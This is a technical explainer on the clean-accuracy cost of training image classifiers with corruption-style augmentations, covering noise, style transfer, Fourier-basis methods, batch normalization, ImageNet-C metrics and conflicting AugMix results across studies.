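# The clean-accuracy cost of training on corrupted images, and how to reduce it

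## Training on corrupted images: the basic ideas

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "truck" or "tabby cat". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and those trained only on clear photographs tend to fail on pictures that are grainy, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. A common remedy is to corrupt some of the training pictures on purpose. This usually makes the network more accurate on corrupted pictures but often makes it less accurate on clear ones, a loss called the clean-accuracy cost.

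### How a classifier learns

A network is trained on pictures that people have labelled. It converts the pixel values of a picture into a probability for each category. A loss function scores the result, giving a small loss when the correct label received a high probability and a large loss when it did not. The training program takes a small group of pictures at a time (a batch), calculates how a slight change in each of the network's internal weights would alter the loss, and adjusts the weights to lower it. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. After training, researchers test the network on held-out pictures, which were not used for training. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the network classifies correctly.

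Most research on this subject uses the same few image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 categories, with only 500 training images for each. ImageNet is far larger, and its usual version has over a million training images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how its builders collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had people sort them into 1,000 categories, with one label per image. Researchers normally report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images because the organizers never released the labels of the official test set (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, 2024).

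Augmentation means altering a training picture while keeping its label. Ordinary augmentation mirrors pictures left to right or crops them at random. A mirrored truck is still a truck, and a network trained on both versions cannot rely on which way the cab faces. Augmentation can greatly reduce errors. An early network that Krizhevsky lists as a baseline misclassified 18% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures without it and 11% with it. Corruption-style augmentation applies the same idea using changes that damage the picture. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant direction in research on robustness to corruption.

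### Three ways to damage a picture

The simplest method is to add random grain. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, give a typical recipe for pictures whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). At each training step the program picks a standard deviation at random between zero and a chosen maximum. It then draws a separate number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with that standard deviation for every pixel, adds it, and cuts off any value that falls outside the range:

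$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x + n), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2), \qquad s \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0, \sigma_{\max}).$$

Yin and colleagues set the maximum standard deviation to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet. At a standard deviation of 0.1, about two thirds of the pixels shift by less than a tenth of the full brightness range. The maximum is a measure of augmentation strength, which is how far an augmentation moves a picture from its original. The share of training pictures that are corrupted is a separate setting. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) varied that share from 0 to 100%. Besides Gaussian noise, they tried blur and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels fully dark or fully bright.

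A short calculation shows what the grain does to training. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, expand the loss $\mathcal{L}$ around the clean picture to second order. Gaussian noise has an average of zero, so the first-order term vanishes and the expected loss on noisy pictures becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x})] \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

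Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and its trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, is the sum of the loss's curvature along each pixel. Training on noisy images therefore approximates training on clean ones with an added penalty on curvature, and doubling the standard deviation of the noise quadruples the penalty. The approximation is good only for fairly weak noise, but it shows that the network is no longer minimizing the clean loss alone.

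Style transfer corrupts a photograph differently, by replacing its texture with that of a painting while leaving the outlines of the objects roughly in place. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used it to build Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet picture takes on the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. For example, a lemur keeps its shape and its label, but brushwork replaces its fur.

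The technique, adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), works on feature maps rather than on pixels. A feature map is a grid of numbers inside a network that records how strongly some pattern, such as a stripe or a patch of red, appears at each place in the picture. An encoder network computes feature maps $c$ for the photograph and $s$ for the painting. For each map, AdaIN removes the photograph's own mean $\mu(c)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(c)$ and puts in the painting's:

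$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s) = \sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)} + \mu(s).$$

A decoder network then turns the adjusted maps back into a picture. Geirhos and colleagues stylized each photograph once, at full strength, so their network trained on the same stylized version in every epoch. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) instead draws styles from 1,000 paintings during training, so a photograph usually gets a new style each time. It also blends the stylized and unstylized feature maps in varying proportions.

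The remaining family works on spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness or colour changes across a picture. A clear sky that fades slowly from dark to pale blue has low spatial frequency. Fur, gravel and the sharp edge of a roof have high spatial frequency, because neighbouring pixels differ a great deal. Any picture is a sum of wavy stripe patterns, some broad (low frequency) and some fine (high frequency), and the Fourier transform calculates how strong each one is. Yin and colleagues found that natural photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Noise therefore hides fine detail long before it hides the general layout. Blur also affects mainly fine detail, while fog and changes of contrast act mostly on the low frequencies.

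Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*, turn this into an augmentation by adding a single stripe pattern to each of the red, green and blue channels. For each channel $c$ the program picks a frequency $f$ between 1 and the image size and a direction $\omega$ between 0 and 180 degrees, both uniformly at random. It also picks a strength $\sigma_c$ from an exponential distribution, which makes faint stripes common and strong ones rare. With $A_{f,\omega}$ for the wave, the new channel is

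$$x_c^{a} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(x_c + \sigma_c A_{f_c,\omega_c}\right).$$

The result looks like the original seen through a coloured grating. Other frequency methods transform the whole image and swap or mix the strengths of its waves with those of another image, which takes more computation.

### Measuring robustness to corruption

Corruption robustness is accuracy on test pictures altered by common kinds of damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it for a classifier $f$ and a set of corruptions $C$ as

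$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right],$$

which is the chance that the classifier gives the right label $y$ to a corrupted picture $c(x)$, averaged over the corruptions. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation pictures:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
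- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, so every validation image has 75 corrupted versions. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for the smaller CIFAR images. For a network trained only on clean images, *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites a rise in error from 22% on ImageNet to 64% on ImageNet-C. Results on the smaller benchmarks have since improved considerably. In 2025, Siedel and colleagues reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C.

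The usual summary score for ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's error on each one by the error of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $\bar{E}_c(f)$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$, averaged over the five levels of severity, then

$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f) = \frac{\bar{E}_c(f)}{\bar{E}_c(\text{AlexNet})},$$

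and mCE is the average of the 15 values, usually written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that serves as the standard test model in much of this research, scored 76.7 after ordinary training.

A network can lower its mCE just by getting better at classification in general. ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error before dividing, most of the apparent progress from AlexNet to ResNet disappeared. Conversely, when an augmentation lowers clean accuracy, mCE may understate how well the network withstands corruption. It is safest to read mCE alongside clean error.

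Papers also scale mCE differently, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. Hendrycks and colleagues use plain average error on the CIFAR versions, with no reference model. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) mostly divide by the error of their own baseline network, so a score of 1.0 means no better than ordinary training.

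Training on the corruptions used for testing also raises a question of fairness. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the corruptions in their benchmark to be new to the network, and they discourage training on them because a network trained on one kind of corruption may have learned little about corruption in general. AugMix, an augmentation that blends several altered copies of an image, therefore leaves out every operation that overlaps with the benchmark. Training with Gaussian noise overlaps with the benchmark because Gaussian noise is one of its 15 corruptions, so Gontijo Lopes and colleagues also report a score that excludes the three noise types.

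These benchmarks apply the same corruptions to every network and average the score over many pictures and kinds of damage. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a small change that an attacker calculates to make a particular network fail on a particular picture, so adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. Several remedies for the loss of clean accuracy began in research on such attacks.

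### Batch normalization

One part of the network itself matters for what follows. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 passes a picture through a long series of layers, each of which produces a set of feature maps, or channels. The typical size of the numbers in a channel drifts as training changes the earlier layers, and this makes training slow and delicate. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that brings each channel back to a standard scale:

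$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma\hat{x}+\beta.$$

Here $x$ is a number in the channel, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are a mean and a variance for that channel, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The three pairs of quantities involved are easy to confuse.

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are batch statistics, which the layer computes from every position in the channel across all images in the current batch. The output for one image therefore depends partly on the other images in its batch.

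At test time that dependence is undesirable, and there may be only one picture to classify. The layer then uses running statistics, which are stored averages from training. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, give the standard update, which follows every training batch:

$$\mu_{\mathrm{run}} \leftarrow \lambda\mu_{\mathrm{run}} + (1-\lambda)\mu_{\mathrm{batch}},$$

with the same rule for the variance. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, each new batch contributes a tenth. As Wu and Johnson stress, gradient descent neither uses nor updates these stored values. They simply record what passed through the layer, whether or not that suits the pictures the network will later meet.

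The scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ are ordinary weights that the network learns by lowering the loss. They let it undo the normalization where that would help.

Suppose a channel has mean 2 and variance 4 in the current batch, with $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. Ignoring $\epsilon$, an input of 5 becomes 1.5 after normalization and 4 after scaling and shifting. If the running statistics instead hold a mean of 1 and a variance of 9, the same input becomes about 3.7 at test time. Training on a mix of clean and corrupted images can produce this kind of mismatch, which is one proposed explanation for the loss of clean accuracy. It cannot apply to every network, because some transformers use layer normalization, which keeps no running statistics, as Vaish and colleagues point out.

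### Why more data might hurt

Training on augmented images can reduce accuracy on clean images, even when every label is correct. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that this can happen even in a very simple model. The result is surprising because an augmented image keeps its correct label as long as the object remains recognizable, so adding it should rule out some wrong ways of classifying and leave the right ones available.

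In their smallest example, a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of three inputs. The only original training example involves the third input alone, so it gives no information about the weights on the other two. A learner that chooses the smallest weights that fit its data will set both to zero. Suppose the true values of these two weights are 1 and 0, and we add a training example in which the first two inputs both equal 1. Its correct answer is 1, and the smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5. The estimate of the first weight has improved, but the estimate of the second, which was exactly right, is now wrong. If both inputs average zero in the test data and the second has more than three times the variance of the first, the total squared error goes up.

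The harm came from how the learner set the parameters that the data did not determine, not from a fault in the extra example, and it disappears once the examples cover every direction. This proves only that such harm can occur in a linear model. A deep network trained on noisy photographs may lose accuracy for other reasons.

Deep networks don't always lose accuracy either. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports that the same augmentation can raise clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and lower it on ImageNet. Wiemann and colleagues improved clean accuracy by alternating epochs of noisy images with epochs of clean ones. The puzzle is why more varied training data, all correctly labelled, so often makes a network less accurate on clean images.

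## What counts as a cost, and how large it is

The clean-accuracy cost of an augmentation is the clean accuracy of a model trained without it, minus the clean accuracy of an otherwise identical model trained with it:

$$\text{cost} = A_{\text{without}} - A_{\text{with}}.$$

The cost is the accuracy lost, in percentage points, so a negative cost is a gain. Two runs are "otherwise identical" if they share the network architecture, the training images and their size, the ordinary mirroring and cropping, the number of epochs, and the learning-rate schedule, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

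### Matched and unmatched comparisons

Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) came close to this ideal in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, on crops shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, and changed only the augmentation. The plain network reached 74.88% clean accuracy. AugMix lowered this to 74.25%, a drop of 0.63 points. DeepAugment, which passes each picture through an image-to-image network whose weights and activations have been randomly distorted, lowered it to 72.25%, a drop of 2.63 points. Using both augmentations lowered it by 3.31 points.

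A clean-accuracy cost is separate from a drop in robustness. In the same experiment, DeepAugment lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) from 82.40 to 73.04, so the network became better on corrupted pictures while it became worse on clean ones. Clean accuracy and robustness can also fall together. Calian and colleagues' method, AdversarialAugment, searches for a small distortion of an image-to-image network's weights that makes the classifier fail, then trains the classifier on the resulting picture. When they ran it with a compression network that blurs its output, clean accuracy fell 18 points to 56.67% and mCE rose to 86.44.

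Comparing two networks can make a cost look like a gain if one has had more training. Modas's doctoral thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), tests PRIME, an augmentation that combines random filtering, warping and recolouring. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 reached 76.1% clean accuracy and one trained with PRIME reached 77.0%, but the PRIME network started from a fully trained standard network and so had more training in total. Modas also trained ResNet-18, a smaller network, for 100 epochs with and without PRIME on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Clean accuracy was 88.0% without PRIME and 87.1% with it, a cost of 0.9 points.

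Under-training is harder to rule out. Corrupted images are more varied and more difficult than clean ones, so a network may need more epochs to learn them. If both runs stop at the same epoch, the network trained on corrupted images may still be improving when the plain one has finished, in which case longer training would remove part of the measured cost. That part still counts as a cost under the definition above, because the two runs were matched, but it needs a different remedy from a loss that remains however long training lasts.

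### Two opposed effects

Augmentation can raise clean accuracy by reducing overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training pictures that do not carry over to new ones. It can also lower clean accuracy, because the network uses some of its capacity and training time on pictures that look different from the clean distribution, the ordinary pictures on which it will be tested.

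Simple accounting separates the two. Let $T$ be the network's accuracy on the unaltered training pictures and $G$ the gap between that and its clean test accuracy, so that $A = T - G$. Then

$$\text{cost} = (T_{\text{without}} - T_{\text{with}}) - (G_{\text{without}} - G_{\text{with}}).$$

Training on corrupted images has a clean-accuracy cost when it worsens the network's fit to the clean training images by more than it narrows the gap between training and test accuracy. The fit may worsen because of a lasting conflict between fitting clean and corrupted images, or because the network was trained for too few epochs.

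Suppose a network trained on a small dataset correctly classifies 100% of its training pictures and 76% of the test pictures. An augmentation that lowers training accuracy to 97% and narrows the gap from 24 points to 19 has a cost of 3 − 5 = −2 points, which is a gain. Now suppose a network trained on a large dataset correctly classifies 79% of its training pictures and 76% of the test pictures. The gap is only 3 points, so there is little overfitting to remove. If the augmentation again lowers training accuracy by 3 points but narrows the gap only to 1 point, the cost is 3 − 2 = 1 point. These invented figures show why the same augmentation might help on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training pictures per category, and hurt on ImageNet.

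*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Weebum Yoo and Sung Whan Yoon, 2025) derives a bound with a similar structure. A network's error on new pictures is at most the sum of three terms: its error on the augmented training pictures, a measure of how far the new pictures differ from the training distribution, and a complexity term that shrinks when the augmentation covers a wider neighbourhood around each original. For clean test pictures the second term should be close to zero, and the other two move in opposite directions as the augmentation widens. But the derivation assumes that the network fits the augmented pictures perfectly, which sets the first term to zero and so removes the source of the cost. A small network on ImageNet does not fit even the clean training pictures perfectly, so we cannot use the bound to predict which effect will be larger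 there.

### The same augmentations on four datasets

Yoo and Yoon also measured clean accuracy for five augmentations on four datasets. Besides AugMix and DeepAugment, they tested RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen standard operations such as rotations and colour changes; PixMix, which blends a picture with other, structurally complex pictures; and random style transfer. The table gives the change in clean accuracy in percentage points, so a change of −1 is a cost of 1 point.

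| Augmentation | ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 69.48% | 64.74% | 90.25% | 64.82% |
| AugMix | −0.15 | +0.34 | +5.35 | +5.58 |
| RandAugment | −0.63 | +5.35 | +5.52 | +9.38 |
| PixMix | −2.62 | +2.23 | +5.50 | +9.86 |
| DeepAugment | −4.43 | +4.76 | −9.33 | −15.57 |
| Random style transfer | −15.13 | −14.14 | +0.34 | −26.06 |

All five augmentations lowered accuracy on ImageNet, while three of them raised it by 5 to 10 points on the CIFAR datasets. The ImageNet figures come from a single 50-epoch run of ResNet-18, while the CIFAR figures are averages over three 200-epoch runs of WideResNet-40-2, a 40-layer network with extra channels. Comparing these figures alone therefore cannot separate the effect of the dataset from that of the network or the training length.

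Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 100,000 small training pictures, gives a better comparison. Yoo and Yoon trained ResNet-18 on it for 50 epochs, as they did on ImageNet, and four of the five augmentations went from lowering clean accuracy to raising it. Tiny ImageNet has less than a tenth as many training pictures, so these networks trained for far fewer steps. If under-training were the main cause of the accuracy drops on ImageNet, the drops should have been larger here. The result fits the overfitting account better, although picture size and the number of categories also changed.

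The smallest ImageNet loss, 0.15 points in one run, could be due to chance. With 50,000 validation images and an accuracy near 70%, the choice of test images alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.2 points, and training the same network again would add more variation. The losses of 4 and 15 points are much too large to explain this way.

The CIFAR gains may also be overstated. In *AugMax*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) trained the same WideResNet-40-2 for the same 200 epochs. With only mirroring and small shifts, it reached 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and 76.19% on CIFAR-100, while Yoo and Yoon's plain networks reached 90.25% and 64.82%. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues' plain network beat every augmented network in the table. Adding AugMix to that network's training improved its accuracy by less than one point on either dataset.

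Results from other networks follow the same pattern. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, AugMix raised the CIFAR-100 accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 77.99% to 78.23% but lowered that of a stronger network, ResNeXt-29, from 79.95% to 78.58%. Calian and colleagues found a large gain on CIFAR-10, from 91.17% to 96.09%, but their plain network was also weak. Some of this pattern could arise by chance, since a baseline that happens to score low makes any gain look larger, but chance can hardly account for a difference of 11 points between two baselines. The large gains probably occurred partly because the plain networks lacked some regularization that a better training recipe would have supplied.

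DeepAugment lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9.33 points in Yoo and Yoon's experiments, but Calian and colleagues reported a gain of 1.43 points. The two groups used different networks and training recipes, and DeepAugment's reliance on image-to-image networks leaves much room for variation when the images are only 32 pixels wide. The cost depends on the whole training set-up, so a single figure for DeepAugment would be misleading.

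### Does nearness to the original predict the cost?

Predicting the drop in clean accuracy before training would be useful. Yoo and Yoon proposed a quick check on an augmentation, though they designed it to predict robustness. It measures the distance between each augmented picture and its original (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences) and records the fraction of augmented pictures within a chosen distance. According to their theory, an augmentation that produces some pictures close to the original leads training to a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and flat minima generalize better.

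The measure predicts the clean-accuracy cost only at the extremes. Style transfer put just 0.08% of ImageNet pictures within a distance of 50 from their originals, and it lowered clean accuracy by far the most. But AugMix and DeepAugment put similar shares within that distance, 3.17% and 3.11%, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.15 and 4.43 points respectively. RandAugment's share was 1.04%, a third of DeepAugment's, yet its accuracy loss was only one seventh as large.

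On CIFAR-100, the two methods with almost no nearby pictures, DeepAugment and style transfer, were also the two that lost accuracy. Among the other three, AugMix had the most nearby pictures and the smallest gain, while PixMix had the fewest and the largest gain, the reverse of the expected order. One likely reason is that the measure counts only a small minority of the pictures. If 3% of the augmented pictures are near their originals, the other 97% supply nearly all of the training signal, but the measure doesn't capture how far away they are or how they were changed. Yoo and Yoon found only a weak correlation between clean accuracy and robustness, with examples of all four combinations of better and worse.

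### Stronger pictures

Each of PRIME's three transformations has a strength setting $\sigma$ and leaves the image unchanged when $\sigma$ is zero. Modas varied augmentation strength by multiplying all three settings by a common factor $\alpha$, and trained a new ResNet-18 for each of 100 values of $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 100 on CIFAR-10, and for each of 20 values between 0.01 and 100 on ImageNet-100.

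As $\alpha$ rose from its lowest values, accuracy on corrupted pictures improved and clean accuracy declined. Corruption robustness peaked at an $\alpha$ of about 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and about 1 on ImageNet-100. Beyond the peak, both accuracies fell slightly. The CIFAR-10 peak is at about a fifth of PRIME's normal strength, so a setting that looks reasonable to the eye can be well beyond the useful range. These networks trained for only 30 epochs, so under-training may account for some of the decline at high strength.

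Strength settings are comparable only within one method. On CIFAR-10, Calian and colleagues let AdversarialAugment change the weights of two image-to-image networks by the same relative amount, 1.5%. The classifier's clean accuracy rose from 91.17% to 93.37% with a network built for sharpening pictures, but fell to 75.18% with a compression network, whose pictures were much less similar to the originals.

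Clean accuracy also depends on how the augmentation chooses its settings. Wang and colleagues compared several versions of an AugMix-style pipeline using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where the plain network's clean accuracy was 77.99%. Choosing all the settings at random gave 78.23%. When a search picked the rotation angles, shifts and similar settings that most confused the network, and only the blending stayed random, clean accuracy fell to 72.36%. When the search controlled the blending as well, clean accuracy fell to 56.61%, and accuracy on corrupted images was 38.65%, compared with 48.46% for the plain network.

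Making the pictures harder can also raise clean accuracy. When Calian and colleagues used the sharpening network, clean accuracy rose from 91.01% to 93.37% as they extended the search for confusing pictures from zero steps to ten. Their method limits how far the search can go and pulls back any picture that has become too unlike its original. A search within a narrow range may therefore mainly reduce overfitting, while one free to choose extreme settings produces pictures from which the network learns little about clean ones.

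### More augmented pictures

Modas also varied the number of augmented pictures, adding between 1 and 10 PRIME versions of each picture to the training set before training began. Adding $k$ versions makes the training set $k+1$ times as large, so Modas divided the number of epochs by $k+1$ to keep the total number of weight updates the same.

This design sharply reduces the network's exposure to clean pictures. With one added version, half of the training set is clean, and a 100-epoch budget becomes 50 passes through the set. With ten, one picture in eleven is clean and there are about nine passes. Clean accuracy still stayed around 93.4% on CIFAR-10 and around 87% on ImageNet-100 regardless of the number of versions. That is roughly 1.6 points and 1 point below the 95.0% and 88.0% that the same type of network scored under ordinary training. The extra versions did improve robustness, raising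 accuracy on the corrupted ImageNet-100 pictures from about 65% with one version to 67.2% with four.

In this experiment, the first augmented copy caused nearly all of the loss in clean accuracy, and the next nine added almost nothing. Extra copies may do less harm with PRIME than with other methods, because PRIME blends each augmented picture with the original using random weights, and the original contributes at least a quarter of the result on average. The experiment started with half of the training set augmented, so it doesn't show the effect of smaller shares.

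### AugMix on ImageNet: a loss or a gain?

The most awkward disagreement is over whether AugMix lowers accuracy on clean ImageNet images. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by 1.77 points. Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced the method, reported that it cut ResNet-50's clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%, a gain of 1.5 points in accuracy. The four comparisons differ in network size and training length.

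| Study | Network | Epochs | Without AugMix | With AugMix | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and Yoon | ResNet-18 | 50 | 69.48% | 69.33% | 0.15 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 90 | 69.83% | 68.06% | 1.77 |
| Calian and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 90 | 74.88% | 74.25% | 0.63 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 180 | 76.1% | 77.6% | −1.5 |

Two comparisons give rough estimates of how network size and training length affect AugMix's cost. At 90 epochs, going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 reduces the cost from 1.77 to 0.63 points, a difference of 1.14. With ResNet-50, going from 90 to 180 epochs turns the cost of 0.63 into a gain of 1.5, a difference of 2.13. These estimates suggest that both factors help AugMix and that training length contributes more. This is plausible because a larger network has the capacity to learn more varied pictures, and a longer run gives it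 time to do so.

The estimate is fragile, however, because the two 90-epoch studies also used different image sizes, batch sizes and learning-rate schedules. If longer training reliably reduced the cost, the 50-epoch run, which was the shortest, should have had the largest cost, but it had almost none. The plain ResNet-18 networks in the first two rows scored within 0.4 points of each other, so the disagreement comes mainly from the AugMix runs. Something in the recipe other than network size and training length must affect the result by a point or more.

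The comparison in the last row may also be unfair, because its baseline error of 23.9% is exactly what Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for an ordinary ResNet-50 in their corruption benchmark. If the AugMix comparison reused that network, only the augmented model was trained on the longer schedule, and some of the 1.5-point gain may come from the extra epochs. Modas lists similar accuracies, 76.1% and 77.5%, but took both models from earlier work, so those figures don't show whether the extra epochs contributed.

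A fair baseline for the 180-epoch result would be a plain ResNet-50 trained for 180 epochs with the same schedule. But an epoch of AugMix takes longer than an ordinary one. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues measured 3,622 seconds per epoch for AugMix and 2,669 for ordinary training, so 90 epochs of AugMix take as long as about 122 ordinary ones. For a user with a fixed computing budget, a fair comparison would give the plain network those additional epochs. Testing whether AugMix conflicts with clean accuracy at all would instead require training both networks until neither improves, tuning the ordinary regularization of each, and repeating the runs with several random seeds. None of the four comparisons does all of this, and until one does, the effect of AugMix on clean ImageNet accuracy is best taken as between a loss of two points and a gain of one and a half.

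## Loss of fine detail and texture

One explanation for the loss of clean accuracy is that training on corrupted images teaches a network to give little weight to fine detail and texture, such as the barring on a feather or the weave of a basket. These features help identify objects in clean photographs, but noise and style transfer make them unreliable in the training images. The network then misclassifies some clean test images that it could have classified correctly by using those features.

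Ignoring fine detail lowers clean accuracy only if the detail carries information that the rest of the image lacks. A network can ignore a zebra's stripes without losing accuracy if the outline is enough to identify the animal.

### Noise in linear regression

Linear regression has an exact solution, so it gives the clearest view of the mechanism. Suppose a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs that average zero and are uncorrelated with one another. Each input is then a separate direction in the data. One of them has variance $v$ and true weight $w$, and the training program adds independent noise of variance $s$ to it. (Earlier formulas used $s$ for the standard deviation of noise. Here it is the variance, which is the square of that.) If the model learns the weight $\hat{w}$, this input adds

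$$v(w-\hat{w})^2 + s\hat{w}^2$$

to the average squared error. The first term is the error from using the wrong weight, and the second is the noise that passes through the weight into the prediction. A smaller weight lets through less noise but wastes more of the signal. With plenty of training data, the best compromise is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{v}{v+s}\,w.$$

A clean test input has no noise, so only the first term counts there. Substituting the learned weight gives the extra error on clean inputs:

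$$v\left(\frac{s}{v+s}\right)^2 w^2.$$

With a noise variance of $s = 0.04$ (a standard deviation of 0.2), a direction of variance 1 keeps 96% of its weight, while a direction of variance 0.01 keeps 20%. On clean inputs, the extra error is about 0.15% of the strong direction's signal and 64% of the weak one's. This noise level is realistic for ImageNet. Yin and colleagues drew the standard deviation uniformly between 0 and 0.4, which gives an average variance of about 0.053 before clipping, and in a linear model only the average variance matters.

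For a given true weight, the extra clean error is largest when $v$ equals $s$, because a much stronger direction keeps nearly all its weight and a much weaker one contributed little in the first place. The largest losses therefore come from directions about as strong as the noise, and from fainter ones with large true weights.

The same reasoning applies to images if each input is the strength of one wave in the image's Fourier transform. Photographs are strongest at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all of them, so training with noise barely changes the weights on broad patterns and shrinks the weights on the finest patterns the most.

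### Bishop's result

The term $s\hat{w}^2$ penalizes large weights, and linear regression with such a penalty is called ridge regression. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) points out that, for linear models, adding noise matches ridge regression exactly at any noise level. Neural networks are not linear, but Bishop showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995) that weak noise has a similar effect on them.

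Bishop expanded the network's outputs around the clean input and averaged over the noise. With half the squared difference as the error measure, this gives the clean error plus two terms proportional to the noise variance. One contains the squared slopes of the outputs, where a slope is how fast an output changes as an input changes. The other contains the curvature of the outputs multiplied by the network's remaining error. The curvature penalty that Wiemann and colleagues derived for noisy pictures combines these two terms.

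The curvature term turns out not to matter for weak noise. A flexible network with plenty of data ends up predicting the average target for each input, apart from a deviation proportional to $s$. The average error that multiplies the curvature is therefore also proportional to $s$, which makes the whole term proportional to $s^2$ and negligible. What remains is

$$\frac{s}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right],$$

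where $y_k$ is an output, $x_i$ is an input such as a pixel value, and the average runs over the clean data. In a linear model the slope is simply the weight, so this is the ridge penalty again. Training with weak noise favours a smooth network, one whose outputs change slowly as the pixels change. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) restates the result for models that fit their training data almost exactly: noise leads them towards functions that are flat around each training point.

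The derivation assumes weak noise, but a standard deviation of up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 is not weak. For the usual classification loss, Bishop's penalty also divides each squared slope of the predicted probability $y$ by $y(1-y)$. When a logistic function converts a raw score into $y$, this equals multiplying the squared slope of the raw score by $y(1-y)$. That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%, so for the same slope of the raw score, the penalty is about 25 times smaller on pictures that the network classifies with 99% confidence than on those it classifies with 50%.

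Moreover, a classifier only needs to give the right category the highest score. Shrinking every weight in a linear model by a tenth would increase its squared error but change none of its predicted labels, although uneven shrinkage can change some. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022), a theoretical study of linear models, found that the harmful biases from augmentation often disappear when performance is measured by classification error instead of squared error. The regression formula therefore helps identify which patterns lose weight, but it is a poor guide to how many points of accuracy the classifier loses as a result.

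### How much fine detail is worth

Neural networks can recognise many objects from fine detail alone. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures passed through a severe high-pass filter, which removes all but the highest frequencies. The networks reached more than 50% accuracy on 1,000 categories, using patterns that people can barely see. With a severe low-pass filter, which left only blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30%.

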